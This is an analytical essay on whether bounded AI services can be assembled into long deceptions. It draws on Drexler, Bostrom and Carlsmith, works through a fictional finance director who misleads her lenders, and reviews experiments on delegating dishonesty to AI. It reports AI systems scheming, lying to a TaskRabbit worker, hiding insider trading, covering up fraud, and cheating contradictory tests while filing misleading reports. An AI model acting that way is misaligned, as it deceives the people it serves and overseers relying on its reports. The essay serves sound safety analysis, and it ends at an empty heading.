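# Human operators who supply the long-term plan behind short deceptive AI tasks

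## What are bounded AI services, and why are they thought unable to scheme?

An AI service is a system that carries out one bounded task for a client, such as translating a letter, and then stops. Much of the writing on the dangers of advanced AI is instead about a single general-purpose agent with its own goals, which might deceive the people in charge of it for years, until it no longer needed them. Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, that a large enough collection of services could do everything people might want from such an agent. He called this collection comprehensive AI services (CAIS).

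Part of the appeal of bounded AI services is safety. A system whose task ends once it has translated a letter gains nothing from a scheme that would succeed only next year. But the person who requested the translation may have such a scheme, and could perhaps carry it out through many short tasks that each look harmless. How much that possibility matters depends on what the services lack, and so on the details of the argument that they cannot scheme.

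### Narrow tasks, broad knowledge

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah (2019), in a summary also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, reduced the definition of a service to producing a bounded result with bounded resources in a bounded time. These three limits apply to the job, not to how much the system knows or how well it performs.

Translation is the standard example. The system takes in text, produces a translation, and the task ends. A really good translator would need to know a great deal about the world, including chemistry to translate a chemistry textbook and some understanding of why people act as they do to translate a novel. Drexler expects strong incentives to build in more and more of this knowledge. Yet Google's neural translation system has no goal beyond the sentence it is translating, and on his view a far more intelligent version would have no wider goal either. He can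 therefore speak without alarm of a "superintelligent" service, meaning one that is extremely competent at its assigned task. The service need not keep learning while in use, because developers can train it, freeze it and release it as fixed software.

An episode is the stretch of activity over which developers train or direct a system to do well. For a game-playing program, it might be one game. Shah counts even agents trained by reinforcement learning (rewarding actions that turn out well) as services, provided their work comes in episodes. So a service may take many steps and look purposeful, as long as its purpose stops at the end of the episode.

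The services are called "comprehensive" because creating a new service is itself one of their tasks. When no existing service can do a job, a service-building service trains a new system for it or combines old ones. The collection as a whole is then generally capable, although no single service needs a goal that lasts beyond its own job.

### What a treacherous turn requires

Bounded AI services are supposed to rule out what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the treacherous turn. In *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagines researchers testing an AI in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do no harm. The AI behaves well, and its behaviour improves as it gets smarter, so they let it out. Once it is strong enough, it strikes without warning and starts to remake the world according to its own values.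 In the central version of the scenario, the AI's earlier good behaviour was a deliberate strategy.

For that strategy to work, the AI needs several things together:

- an aim that reaches beyond the present task, since otherwise there is nothing to wait for;
- awareness that people are overseeing it and would interfere if they knew its aim;
- patience, in the sense of giving up what it could grab now for more later;
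- memory, or some other way of staying consistent from one occasion to the next;
- the ability to choose its moment, which includes telling a real opportunity from a test.

In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a similar but shorter list of conditions for what he calls scheming, where an AI performs well in training so that it or other AIs will gain power later. The AI has to understand that it is in training, care about what happens after the episode, and believe that performing well now is a way to gain power. His list omits memory. Strictly speaking, a system could do without it by working out the same policy afresh each time, but memory helps in practice. *AI Deception* (2025) links longer context windows and added memory modules to a greater ability to keep a false story consistent.

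Bostrom also warns against reading his scenario too narrowly. An AI might accept being shut down, or even deliberately malfunction in some reassuring way, if it expects the next system to have similar goals and to be trusted more by the engineers. It might also not pretend at first. An AI with the goal of making its sponsor happy does this by being helpful, until it becomes clever enough to see that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. If it is already powerful enough by then, it doesn't need to wait or hide its intentions. In every variant, the AI has a goal that extends beyond its current task, and this is the part of the scenario that Drexler argues against.

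### The argument that services will not scheme

Drexler starts from the view that nearly every practical task has, or could have, natural limits in scope and duration. He includes the higher-level jobs a collection of services would need, such as asking users what they want, configuring systems, monitoring quality and building upgrades. Each of these has a budget and an end point.

The next premise concerns instrumental convergence, Bostrom's thesis that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying in existence, keeping their goals intact, getting smarter, improving their technology and acquiring resources. Drexler accepts this for goals that concern the indefinite future. But if a task ends in two seconds, existing next week contributes nothing to it, and any effort put into next week is taken away from the task. Developers who optimise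 a service for both quality and efficiency will therefore eliminate off-task actions, modelling and planning. Shah compares this to vehicle design, where optimising hard for speed produces a racing car and optimising hard for carrying passengers produces a bus, neither of which is good at everything.

The argument also assumes that people run the services in a certain way. In a chapter on preventing collusion among AI systems, Drexler recommends using fixed copies that keep no memory of earlier problems, and giving each copy only the information relevant to its own problem. It would be hard, though perhaps not impossible, for a system that cannot see what came before to keep up a pretence or choose a moment to act. Drexler also considers a worst case in which very capable systems infer from scraps of information that others like them exist, and settle on a common policy without communicating.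 He replies that such systems would also infer the existence of critics and competitors built to catch them, and would see that collusion was likely to fail.

If all of this holds, a service has no reason to gather power and nothing to wait for. The premise about wasted effort seems the most open to doubt, because it is a prediction about what training will produce, and training is not perfectly efficient. Carlsmith agrees with the premise's direction, since training penalises long-range goals whenever they reduce the model's reward on the episode. He names training on shorter-horizon tasks as one fairly simple way to lower the risk. His rough probability of scheming, about 25%, is for systems somewhat better than human-level, trained on diverse, long-horizon, real-world work, which is close to the opposite of what a translator does.

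Shah notes an important exception to the argument in a parenthesis. The dangerous subgoals can still arise if they help with the task before the time runs out. Drexler's report gives an example from a conversation with the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky around 1990, in which a system asked only to play the best possible game of chess could pursue that goal by turning every resource it can reach into chess-playing machinery. A narrow subject therefore gives no protection. Safety has to come from the limits on time and resources, and looser limits protect less. A translator with two seconds has no time to seek power, but a service with a month to raise a company's sales might find that getting a bigger budget and keeping some managers uninformed would help it do so within the month. Carlsmith makes the same point about models that care only about reward on the episode. They can fake good intentions,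 or even try to escape human control, if that earns the reward, and this is more of a worry when episodes are long.

Shah also thought the reassurance about frozen software did not address the worry that a system that no longer learns can still plan while in use, particularly if it can write to an external memory.

Some services have the bounded task of writing a plan. In the comments under Shah's summary, Wei Dai asked why a planning service with the task of curing cancer would not come up with a plan that involved deceiving the people who might stop it. Shah answered that the subgoals would then be "one level up", belonging to the plan and not to the service. He expected problems to be easier to find and fix there, but admitted that he couldn't really say why. His answer about subgoals seems right, but anyone who wanted to could still carry out a deceptive plan that the service had written.

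Drexler cautioned that no clear line separates agents from non-agents, that services working together might develop unintended agent-like behaviour, and that advanced services could empower bad actors.

### Where does an episode actually end?

The argument depends heavily on the episode having a known end, which is easy to misjudge. Carlsmith distinguishes two meanings of "episode". The intuitive episode is whatever unit seems natural, such as one game for a chess program or one conversation for a chatbot. The incentivized episode is the period after an action over which training puts pressure on the model, because only consequences within that period affect how training adjusts it. If training runs from 1 January to 1 July, the incentivized episode could be much shorter than six months, but it cannot be longer, because nothing that happened after 1 July affected the training.

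The period that developers call an episode can be shorter than the period over which training teaches an agent to seek reward. Suppose that each day an agent can either take 1 point of reward for itself or give 10 points to the next day's agent, and the developers call each day an episode. Under basic policy-gradient methods, which make rewarded actions more likely, agents learn to take the point. Q-learning, which estimates how valuable each action is, can have a different effect. Carlsmith reports a 2020 experiment by Krueger and colleagues in which the Q-learning algorithm ignored reward on future days, yet under some settings the agents learned to give the points to the next day's agent almost 90% of the time.

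An outer layer of selection can have a similar effect. Suppose developers let a thousand agents play a hundred games each and keep the agent that does best in its last game. This creates some pressure to sacrifice early games for the last one, even if every game counts as its own episode.

A short incentivized episode doesn't guarantee a short-term goal. A model that developers train to collect gold coins within ten minutes might learn to want coins within ten minutes, or coins for all time. Both goals could earn the same reward in training, so reward alone would not be enough to distinguish them. The short episode helps by removing direct pressure towards the longer-term goal, but determining whether a service is bounded still requires examining how developers trained it, not just the name of its task.

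Something similar happens after training when one job's output becomes the next job's input, so a chain of bounded tasks may reach much further than any single task in it. *LH-Deception* (2025), a framework for simulating deception over long interactions, criticizes existing tests for using independent cases, since in extended work earlier outputs shape the context for later ones. Steps that look innocent individually can then mislead when combined.

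### Deception inside a single task

Even if the bounds hold, the service may still lie. During a task, it has as much reason as any other system to mislead someone if doing so helps with the task. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) recounts the best-known example, from 2023. OpenAI's GPT-4 needed help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots, so it told a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs, that it had a vision impairment. The lie had no further purpose once the puzzle was solved. This can be called task-local deception, meaning a misleading output that serves only the current task.

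A model that cares only about reward on the episode responds to tests differently from a schemer. Carlsmith suggests giving a model an episode in which bad behaviour will earn reward, and telling the model so. A model that cares only about that reward should then reveal what it is prepared to do, while a schemer has a reason to keep hiding it, because the payoff it cares about comes later.

Misleading outputs can arise in three ways, which differ in who is responsible. In requested deception, the operator (the person or organisation that assigns the tasks and uses the results) asks for something false, such as a fake customer review or a message in someone else's name. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) finds good evidence that models can do this and will do it when instructed.

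Unrequested deception is a falsehood that the operator did not ask for, and the operator may be the one deceived. *Lessons from a Chimp* describes an experiment in which a model managed a stock portfolio. The model had an insider tip and was under pressure from a manager's email about poor results. When it later reported on its trading, it sometimes hid its use of the tip, and its written reasoning showed that it did so on purpose. *DecepEval* (2026), a benchmark covering tool use, coding and long-horizon work, includes more routine cases in which agents passed on conclusions that moved the task along but conflicted with the actual state of the work. One agent, on an aviation safety task, cited an authorisation it had already learned was invalid and asked for the release to go ahead without mentioning the problem.

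The border between these two is blurry. In a cybersecurity task from the same benchmark, the written procedure requires independent verification before the job is marked complete, but the agent is urged to carry on and report success. Whoever gave that instruction did not quite ask the agent to lie, but the agent could hardly comply without lying.

A service can also repeat a falsehood because its operator supplied it. If the operator gives a summarising service invented sales figures, the service can produce a clear and accurate summary of them. *Lessons from a Chimp* defines deception as involving an attempt to mislead, and the service has made no such attempt. Drexler recommends limiting the information each service receives to guard against collusion, but this makes such cases easier to bring about, since a service that sees only its own task has little to check the figures against. Similarly,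 a translator that faithfully renders a forged letter into French has done its job well, and an inspector who examined only the translator would find nothing wrong with it.

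## How can a person supply the plan that the services lack?

An AI service that accurately translates a forged letter has helped with one lie. To deceive the same people for a year, someone must also decide what they should keep believing, tell them a series of things that fit together, and calm them when they become suspicious. A service that stops after each task doesn't do any of this on its own, but the person who assigns the tasks can.

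### The argument in premises

In outline, the argument runs as follows.

1. A long deception needs an aim that outlasts any one task, a record of past statements, decisions about order and timing, a way of responding to suspicion, and the misleading statements themselves.
2. No single bounded service performs all of these functions.
3. A person can perform the functions that the services lack, and can use the services' outputs for the rest.
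4. Therefore, even if no service could carry out a long deception by itself, the services and their operator together may be able to.

The functions are close to the requirements for a treacherous turn, but a single system doesn't have to meet them all. Defenders of bounded services should accept that no single service performs every function, since this is more or less what they claim. If they were wrong and one service did perform them all, the operator would be unnecessary and the older worry about a scheming AI would return, so denying this premise would not make anyone safer.

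The argument depends mainly on the premise about the person. People can obviously hold long-term aims and keep track of their lies, as fraudsters did for centuries before there were computers. It is less obvious that these functions can be separated from writing the misleading statements, so that the writer need not know the plan. They clearly can be separated for a written report. This is harder in a live interview, because a good questioner jumps from topic to topic, and the person answering needs the whole story in mind to avoid contradicting it.

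Richard Ngo raised a similar difficulty in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), though his aim was to show that a collection of services would struggle to compete with a single unified agent. He doubted that complex tasks generally divide into separate subtasks. His example was the essay he was writing, which required him to hold an overall impression of Drexler's ideas and keep revising it. Applied to deception, his point doesn't refute the premise, but it suggests how much work the operator will have, because the operator has to do whatever can't be divided. The operator might spend a few hours a month on a scheme that consists mostly of documents, but could end up doing nearly all the work in one that consists mostly of conversations.

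The argument shows only that the services and their operator together could carry out a long deception even if no service could do so alone. One possible example is enough to establish that. It doesn't follow that such cases are common or do much damage, and with an honest operator the combination may be perfectly safe.

### A year of reports to the lenders

Suppose the finance director of a furniture manufacturer finds in January that the company has £3 million in the bank. Its loan agreement requires at least £5 million at the end of every month, and the lenders can demand repayment if the balance falls short. The loan comes up for renewal in December. The director believes a large export order will fill the gap by then, and she decides to hide the shortage from the lenders until it does.

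Each month she uses four AI services. One turns the accounts into a report for the lenders, a second produces a cash forecast, a third drafts replies to the lenders' questions, and a fourth writes a notice to staff. Over twelve months they produce 48 outputs. The services keep nothing from one task to the next, and each receives only the material for its own document.

In January the director counts £2.5 million of unpaid invoices as money already received, and gives the report service a cash figure of £5.5 million. The service sets out the figures neatly and adds them up correctly. The forecast service starts from the same £5.5 million and assumes, as the director instructed, that customers will pay on time. Staff have noticed that the company is buying less, so she has the notice service explain a spending freeze as preparation for new accounting software that does not exist.

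In April a lender asks why suppliers are complaining about late payment. The director gives the reply service the question, the latest report and her explanation, again the software, and the service writes a polite reply. She then notes in a private spreadsheet that the staff and the lenders have both heard the software story, and that it will eventually have to end. In July she uses the staff notice to announce that the software is running. The report a week later shows supplier payments returning to normal, so anyone who hears from both groups gets the same story in a sensible order. In September she delays the report for three days, until a customer's payment arrives and makes the bank balance look healthier.

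| Function | What the director does | What the services have |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Tries to reach the December renewal before the lenders find out | The document in hand |
| Record of past statements | Keeps a private spreadsheet | Any earlier document she pastes in |
| Order | Sends the July staff notice before the July report | Nothing |
| Timing | Holds back the September report | A deadline, if she sets one |
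| Response to suspicion | Sees that the April question is dangerous and picks an explanation | The wording of the reply |

The director and the services share much of the work only when responding to suspicion. The reply service may well write a more convincing answer than the director could. But it receives the lender's question as a writing task, and cannot tell that this question, unlike last month's, threatens a scheme.

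The director supplies every falsehood herself, so none of the 48 outputs requires a service to lie. Training the services to be more honest would not have stopped this scheme, though it might have stopped a director who asked outright for a false report.

We can find out who holds the plan by removing the participants one at a time. Suppose the director resigns at the end of May. Her successor checks the bank statement and gives the report service a figure of £3 million, which then appears in the June report. The services do nothing to keep the old story going, because it was never stored in them. The lenders may believe the May report until they read the June one, and then the deception ends.

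Now suppose the director stays and the company loses its forecast service at the end of May. She can make the seven remaining forecasts in a spreadsheet or buy another service, and the scheme continues with 41 outputs from the original services instead of 48. Even if she lost all four services, she could carry on, though she would have to type much more. If an AI were scheming on its own account, as in Bostrom's scenario, dismissing the finance director would make little difference, but removing the AI would end the plan.

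The services mainly supply labour, which can still matter a good deal. Without them, the director might have needed an accountant, an analyst and someone in communications, and would have had to recruit or deceive all three. Those people would have remembered last month's figures and might have discussed their work with each other.

The precautions that Drexler recommends against collusion, such as using copies that keep no memory, do not help here because they guard against a plot among the services. The finance director alone has the aim and sees every document, so she doesn't need the services to plot.

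The finance example is fictional, but *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) and *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) found in experiments that outputs that look acceptable one at a time can combine into a harmful result.

### What Drexler leaves to people

Drexler would probably not be surprised by the finance director's case, since Section 14.5 of his report describes AI services as "neutral in their potential applications" and notes that people can already use them to do harm on purpose. More advanced services could give bad actors further powers, including some that nobody has yet imagined. But he thinks services could also help people detect bad actors and defend against them, and he calls for research into new policies.

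The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Book Review* (2019), observed that Drexler seemed more concerned about misuse by people than about the disasters Bostrom describes, but gave it little space. Alexander thought Drexler seemed to hope that the usual processes would deal with misuse, or that well-meaning people would have superintelligent services on their side. Wei Dai, commenting on Shah's summary of Drexler, complained that a document of hundreds of pages had only three short paragraphs on what Dai calls human safety problems.

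It may also be too generous to call the services "neutral". *Book Review* describes the AI researcher Paul Christiano's worry that AI services will be naturally better at tasks with a clear measure of success, such as increasing a company's profits, than at vaguer ones, such as making the company behave responsibly. It is much easier to tell whether a lender has accepted a report than whether the report gives a fair picture of the company. If Christiano is right, the report service might be more useful to a director who only wants the lenders to accept the figures than to one who wants them to understand the business.

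In chapter 27, Drexler explains why he expects people to keep the big decisions. Speed is crucial in tactical decisions, such as those in missile guidance or high-frequency trading, so competition will push people to hand them to machines. Strategic decisions guide actions over a long period, and their quality matters more than their speed. A system that can make excellent strategic decisions can also suggest excellent options for a person to choose among. Having a person choose need not slow anything down, because a strategy can include fast responses that people have approved in advance. His example is US nuclear strategy, which planners have revised over decades even though it provides for a swift counterstrike. Giving up the final choice would therefore bring little benefit and a growing risk that the system would choose something people do not want.

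By these standards, deciding what to tell the lenders is strategic, because the director has time to think and a lot depends on the answer. She could ask a planning service for options, which might include telling the lenders at once, asking them for a temporary waiver, selling a warehouse, or waiting for the export order. If she waits and covers up the shortage in the meantime, she and the services are still dividing the work as Drexler recommends, because the services advise and write while she decides.

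In Section 28.5, part of a chapter on biomedical research, Drexler argues that continued safety research could let people automate the field thoroughly without accepting extraordinary risks. He adds that if safety need not slow development much, "unsafe development is best viewed as a bad-actor risk." His reasoning seems to be that when a safe method takes little extra time, a developer who uses a dangerous one does so by choice. This remark is about people who build dangerous AI. The finance director builds no AI and uses only services that are safe by Drexler's standard, so his earlier remark about empowering bad actors fits her better.

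The design deliberately leaves the long-term plan to people, so the outcome depends on who those people are. Peter McCluskey, another commenter on Shah's summary of Drexler, took chapter 27 to mean that senior decision-makers would have services capable of producing plans with dangerously broad goals, and would probably restrict access to those services. Restricting access would work only if relatively responsible organisations developed such services well before anyone else had something equally powerful. McCluskey considered that plausible, but also one of the weakest parts of the analysis.

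Restricting access to the planner would not stop the finance director. As a senior decision-maker, she would probably be allowed to use it. She also doesn't need it, since ordinary services for writing reports and letters are enough for her scheme. Wei Dai expected that limiting access to lower-level services would be hard in Drexler's world.

Drexler expects decision-makers to keep their authority "unless forcibly dislodged", perhaps by more powerful people who no longer trust them. The possibility of removal is a safeguard, but the director's deception works against it. The lenders can call in the loan and perhaps force her out, and the 48 documents are meant to keep them from seeing any reason to do so.

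It also matters how many people are involved. In the chapter on biomedical research, Drexler mentions patients, physicians, regulatory agencies, legislatures and citizens' groups, and notes that law and institutional rules often require human oversight. These people have different interests and can object to each other's plans. In the finance example, one person is in charge and controls what everyone else sees. People keep the strategic decisions in both arrangements, but the first looks much safer.

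People might not keep those decisions anyway. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Ngo argues that a chief executive who can't improve on an AI's strategic advice, or on another AI's way of carrying it out, is no longer needed. Companies would then combine their narrow systems into one that makes the decisions, perhaps with an open-ended goal such as maximising shareholder value. This differs from the problem of a dishonest director because people would no longer control the plan. According to Ngo, Drexler agrees that the scenario is dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threat models.

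### Is it "only misuse"?

A defender of bounded services might answer that the finance director is a case of misuse, and that the architecture is not to blame. *AI Safety Part I*, a set of Stanford lecture slides by Alex Stamos, sorts AI safety problems partly by who causes the harm. It separates an AI pursuing misaligned goals from misuse, such as deepfake fraud, where the cause is "a human using AI as a tool". By that definition, the director's case is clearly misuse.

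The objection is also fair to Drexler. Shah, in the discussion under his summary, took Drexler to be arguing only against the risk of accidents with a general AI agent, not against malicious use. If the claim is that a report-writing service will not develop a secret plan to ruin its users, the existence of dishonest users is not evidence against it.

But people may also want to know whether a world that relies on bounded services would be safe from long deceptions. That depends on the whole system in use, including the people, and does not follow from claims about the components. Safety engineers have long insisted on this distinction. *System safety engineering* (2014) quotes Nancy Leveson, a specialist in the field: "Safety is a system property, not a component property". She argues that accidents rarely come from the failure of a single component and usually involve several components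 interacting in ways nobody intended.

A well-known example is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine from the 1980s whose software faults contributed to several fatal overdoses. Some of the same software had run in the earlier Therac-20 without hurting anyone, because that machine had separate hardware to prevent overdoses. It would be hard to say whether the software was safe without saying which machine it was in. Similarly, the report service is harmless when an honest director supplies its figures, but unchanged, it helps deceive the lenders when the director is dishonest.

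The comparison is imperfect because the Therac's software was faulty, while the report service works as intended. If anything, that difference makes the service's contribution harder to find by testing it alone.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply the same idea to AI models in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). A model usually lacks the context to judge whether a request is harmful, so it will help with some harmful requests and refuse some innocent ones. They compare a model that can't be misused to a computer that can't be used for bad things (quoted in Berkman Klein Center, 2024). They prefer defences at the point where an attacker uses the output. Against phishing emails (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money), for example, they recommend email scanners and lists of blocked web addresses, which work whether a person or an AI wrote the message.

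*Safeguards Based on Copyable Context Cannot Provide Reliable Safety for LLMs* (2026) develops the point about context more formally. A safeguard must allow or block an answer before anyone knows what the user will do with it. The same answer may help an authorised professional or an attacker, and the attacker can imitate the professional's request and past conversations. The paper concludes that when evidence of good intentions is this easy to copy, a provider can't offer useful capability, reliable safety and open access all at once. The finance director doesn't need to imitate anyone, because she is an authorised professional making the normal requests of her job.

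The design of individual services still matters. A reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, holds that some safety measures make sense at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or the setting in which people use it. That seems right. A service that refuses to invent a bank balance hinders an operator who asks for one, but it has nothing to refuse if she supplies the balance herself.

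The architecture may not be blameless. *System safety* (2018) gives an example from nuclear plants, where workers may have to transfer a fissionable liquid between vessels of different shapes, and a mistake can start a chain reaction. Managers could treat this as a problem with the workers and improve their training and supervision. Engineers could instead store the liquid in containers that can't be brought close together, which makes an accidental chain reaction virtually impossible. A worker who ignored the rules would still have done wrong, but the choice of containers affects how much harm can follow.

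The same goes for the finance department. If the report service read the cash balance directly from the bank, the January report would have shown £3 million whatever the director typed. This would change the architecture but not the service's goals or abilities. A determined director might still get round it by writing the report herself, since, unlike the nuclear workers in the example, she is acting on purpose. But calling the case "only misuse" overlooks the designers' decision about where the service gets its figures.

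In his comments on Shah's summary of Drexler's report, Wei Dai worried more broadly that the report treats the human side of AI safety as a matter of what people choose to do with their capabilities. He would rather ask "how can we design human-AI systems to minimize total risk". Shah was more hopeful, suggesting that people could develop services to point out their blind spots or warn them when a plan would close off too many options. Such services might help a director who is drifting into trouble without noticing, but one who already intends to deceive her lenders can choose not to use them unless the company or the lenders require her to.

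A better objection than calling it misuse is that the argument proves too much. It applies equally to a finance director who deceives her lenders for a year using a typewriter, which has no aim, memory or sense of timing, yet nobody treats typewriters as a serious danger. The objection is correct as far as it goes. The argument shows only that safe parts don't guarantee a safe whole, which is true of nearly any tool.

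AI services can take over more of the work than a typewriter can, such as turning a few figures into a plausible forecast or answering a suspicious lender in the right tone within a minute. The more of this a service can do, the less time and skill the operator needs, and the more people could run such a scheme, or run several at once. The size of that effect depends on what happens when people actually give deceptive work to AI systems, which an invented example can't show.

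## What do experiments show when people delegate deception to AI systems?

A dishonest scheme run through AI systems works only if the operator is willing to delegate the dishonest work, the systems do it, and the people being deceived keep believing the results. Experiments with thousands of people and dozens of models have tested the operator's willingness and the systems' compliance, though often in tasks worth a few cents. Evidence about lasting belief comes mainly from one small, week-long study.

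### Getting a lie without asking for one

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, used a standard psychology task to test whether people cheat more when they delegate to a machine. Each participant saw ten die rolls on a screen and reported the results, earning from one cent for a reported 1 up to six cents for a reported 6. The true rolls added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who reported ten sixes earned 60.

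In the first study, the researchers randomly assigned 597 people in the United States to four groups. One group reported the rolls themselves. The other three had a simple computer program report them, each instructing it in a different way.

| Who reported, and how | What cheating required | Share who stayed honest |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Entering a false number | About 95% |
| A program following explicit rules | Writing a rule such as "if the die shows 1, report 6" | About 75% |
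| A program learning from examples | Choosing a set of inflated reports for it to copy | About 50% |
| A program with a broad goal | Turning a dial from "maximize accuracy" towards "maximize profit" | About 15% |

A second study, with 801 people, made delegation optional. About half of those who had the option took it, and their honesty rates were nearly the same as in the first study.

Under explicit rules, a participant who wanted extra money had to spell out the false report, but with the dial they only had to express an interest in profit. The program then set a target total between 35 and 60 and changed randomly chosen rolls until the total matched. The participant never decided which roll to misreport and could truthfully say they had never told the program to report a false number.

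People pass up some profitable lies because they don't want to see themselves as dishonest, or to have others see them that way. Köbis and colleagues think the broad goal produced so little honesty because a vague instruction makes it easier to profit from a lie without feeling or looking dishonest. This explanation fits the order of the results, but the evidence for it is indirect. The researchers also asked participants about feelings such as guilt and responsibility, and found no clear pattern in the answers.

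The 15% figure also needs careful interpretation, because only one of the dial's seven positions counted as honest. People who set the dial without thinking would land on that position about 14% of the time, so the result doesn't show that 85% of people want to cheat. The drop from 95% to 75% under explicit rules, which the researchers hadn't expected, is smaller but more convincing, since hardly anyone would write a dishonest rule by accident. Still, a careless dial setting misleads people who rely on the reports as much as a calculated one does.

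These programs could not refuse. The researchers wrote the dial program to inflate the rolls, so the first two studies show what people ask for, not what a modern AI system would do with the same broad goal.

The researchers next tested instructions in ordinary language, which is how people usually direct modern systems. They had 390 people write instructions for a human agent and for an AI agent. By the writers' own account, about 25% of the instructions asked for some cheating, roughly the same as with explicit rules and far less than with the dial. Independent readers put the figure at 40%, mainly because they saw more requests for partial cheating. Some of the difference may come from instructions that only hinted at cheating. Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* (2025) quotes a participant who told the agent to do what it thought was right, then added,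 "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad".

The participants didn't ask the AI for noticeably more cheating than they asked of a person. A later study replaced the die with a tax task. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers and then had to declare it, with 35% of the declared income going to the Red Cross. On average, they wanted an AI agent to declare 82.9% of their income, slightly less than the 85.0% they wanted a human agent to declare.

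People seem to cheat more through a machine than in person, but much of this may come from delegation itself, whether to a machine or a person. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (2022) describes an older experiment on sharing money, in which people who could choose a human representative tended to pick the ones who would give the least away. It also reports a game in which handing decisions to artificial agents made people more cooperative, so delegation doesn't always make people behave worse.

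People can also get a lie without requesting one by choosing a representative with a record of lying. In a supplementary study, Köbis and colleagues showed participants the past reports of several agents and let them choose. They preferred dishonest agents, and were more willing to pick a completely dishonest machine than a completely dishonest person. Similarly, a manager might try three forecasting services and keep the one whose forecasts always please the bank.

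It is hard to know how far these results apply to serious fraud. The most anyone could gain by cheating on the die rolls was 25 cents, and nobody faced punishment. A finance director hiding a £2 million shortage has far more to gain, but she could also go to prison. After both doing the task themselves and delegating it, 74% of participants said they would rather do such a task themselves in future.

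### Do the systems comply?

Köbis and colleagues gave the written instructions to 975 people and to GPT-4. The human agents could earn up to 50 cents for reporting what the writer wanted, but about half of them gave up money to report honestly when asked to cheat fully on the die rolls. Across the die-roll and tax tasks, human agents carried out roughly 25% to 40% of the requests for full cheating.

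AI systems complied much more often. Without any extra warning, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each complied with 98% of the requests to report all sixes, and Llama 3.3 complied with 79%. Average compliance fell to about 60% in the tax task, possibly because tax evasion is a more familiar kind of wrongdoing.

This difference could matter a lot to a scheme that would otherwise need several people's help. Suppose the finance director wants an accountant, an analyst and a communications officer each to write something false, and each agrees 40% of the time, independently of the others. All three will agree about 6% of the time, whereas three AI systems that each comply 95% of the time will all comply about 86% of the time. Real decisions wouldn't be independent like this, and an employee who fears losing her job may be easier to pressure than a stranger who stands to lose 50 cents. Still,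 each person the director replaces with a compliant system is one fewer who might refuse or report the scheme.

The researchers also tried to make the systems less compliant by adding warnings. A general reminder that dishonesty violates fairness and integrity changed GPT-4's behaviour on the die rolls, but GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 still mostly cheated. The most effective warning stated that the system was "not permitted to misreport die-roll outcomes under any circumstances", and the researchers placed it at the end of the user's instruction. A dishonest operator would be unlikely to add that warning. A provider could add it automatically, but would need to know in advance what the task was and what would count as lying in it.

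All four models date from 2023 or 2024, and there doesn't seem to be a direct replication with models from 2026. Newer experiments use other tasks and suggest that compliance depends heavily on the model and the kind of lie.

In *I must delete the evidence* (2026), researchers told 16 models acting as company agents to protect the firm's profits, in a scenario where this meant covering up fraud and violence. Twelve followed the criminal instructions in at least half of the runs, and seven did so systematically. Four resisted, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, even though the latter had been willing to misreport nearly every die roll in work by Köbis and colleagues. A model that refuses to help hide a violent crime may therefore still tell a minor lie. Refusals may not stop a long deception, because the individual lies in it can be very minor.

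*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) is a closer test of current models. Eighteen models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, played customer-service agents in areas such as refunds, insurance claims and debt collection. In one case, a customer was entitled to a refund to her card, but the company preferred to keep the money. The researchers first asked each model a neutral question to check that it knew what the customer was owed. This helps separate lying from ignorance, which earlier experiments often couldn't do.

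The researchers then gave the model either a private business objective that never mentioned lying, or an explicit instruction to deny the entitlement and invent an explanation. Most models made many more false claims under the explicit instruction. With only the business objective, some models rarely made false claims, while others made them in several areas, often by inventing a company policy. An operator who wants a lie could therefore get it from some current models without asking for one, but would have to be more explicit with others.

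Sometimes even a harmless-sounding instruction is enough to lead to deception. In *Trilemma*, Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi (2026) simulated a company where AI agents arranged a work schedule for four employees, three of whom had told their agents only to "handle" it. The agents could read their employees' private messages. Two employees, Alice and Carol, had told friends in confidence that they didn't want to work with a colleague, Bob, because of harassment and sexist comments. One of them had to work with him, and another agent kept asking for the reasons behind everyone's preferences.

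The researchers ran this with seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Of the 140 agents representing Alice or Carol, 135 tried to keep their employee away from Bob, and 107 of those gave false or misleading reasons, such as claiming that Alice was especially well suited to the other task. In this version, the agents had instructions to keep private matters private, but nobody had told them to lie, and some declined to explain. Many people would tell a small lie in that position, and the researchers had deliberately removed easier options, such as letting someone else decide. The result is limited evidence about malicious operators, but it shows how a vague task and a secret can lead an agent to lie without being asked.

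Operators and safety testers may not be able to find out which models will cheat by asking them. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rejected the dishonest shortcut in all 200 written dilemmas. The researchers then gave it programming tasks containing a contradictory test, so that no honest solution could pass everything, and it cheated in 103 of 120 attempts. Only 19 of the 103 reports that followed clearly explained the conflict. Most of the rest were technically accurate, since the tests did pass, but they could leave a reader thinking that the program worked.

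Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in 240 attempts at the same tasks, and they pointed out the contradictory test in 238. When models differ this much, an average compliance rate for "AI" means little, because a dishonest operator can look for a model that complies.

### Does the deception last?

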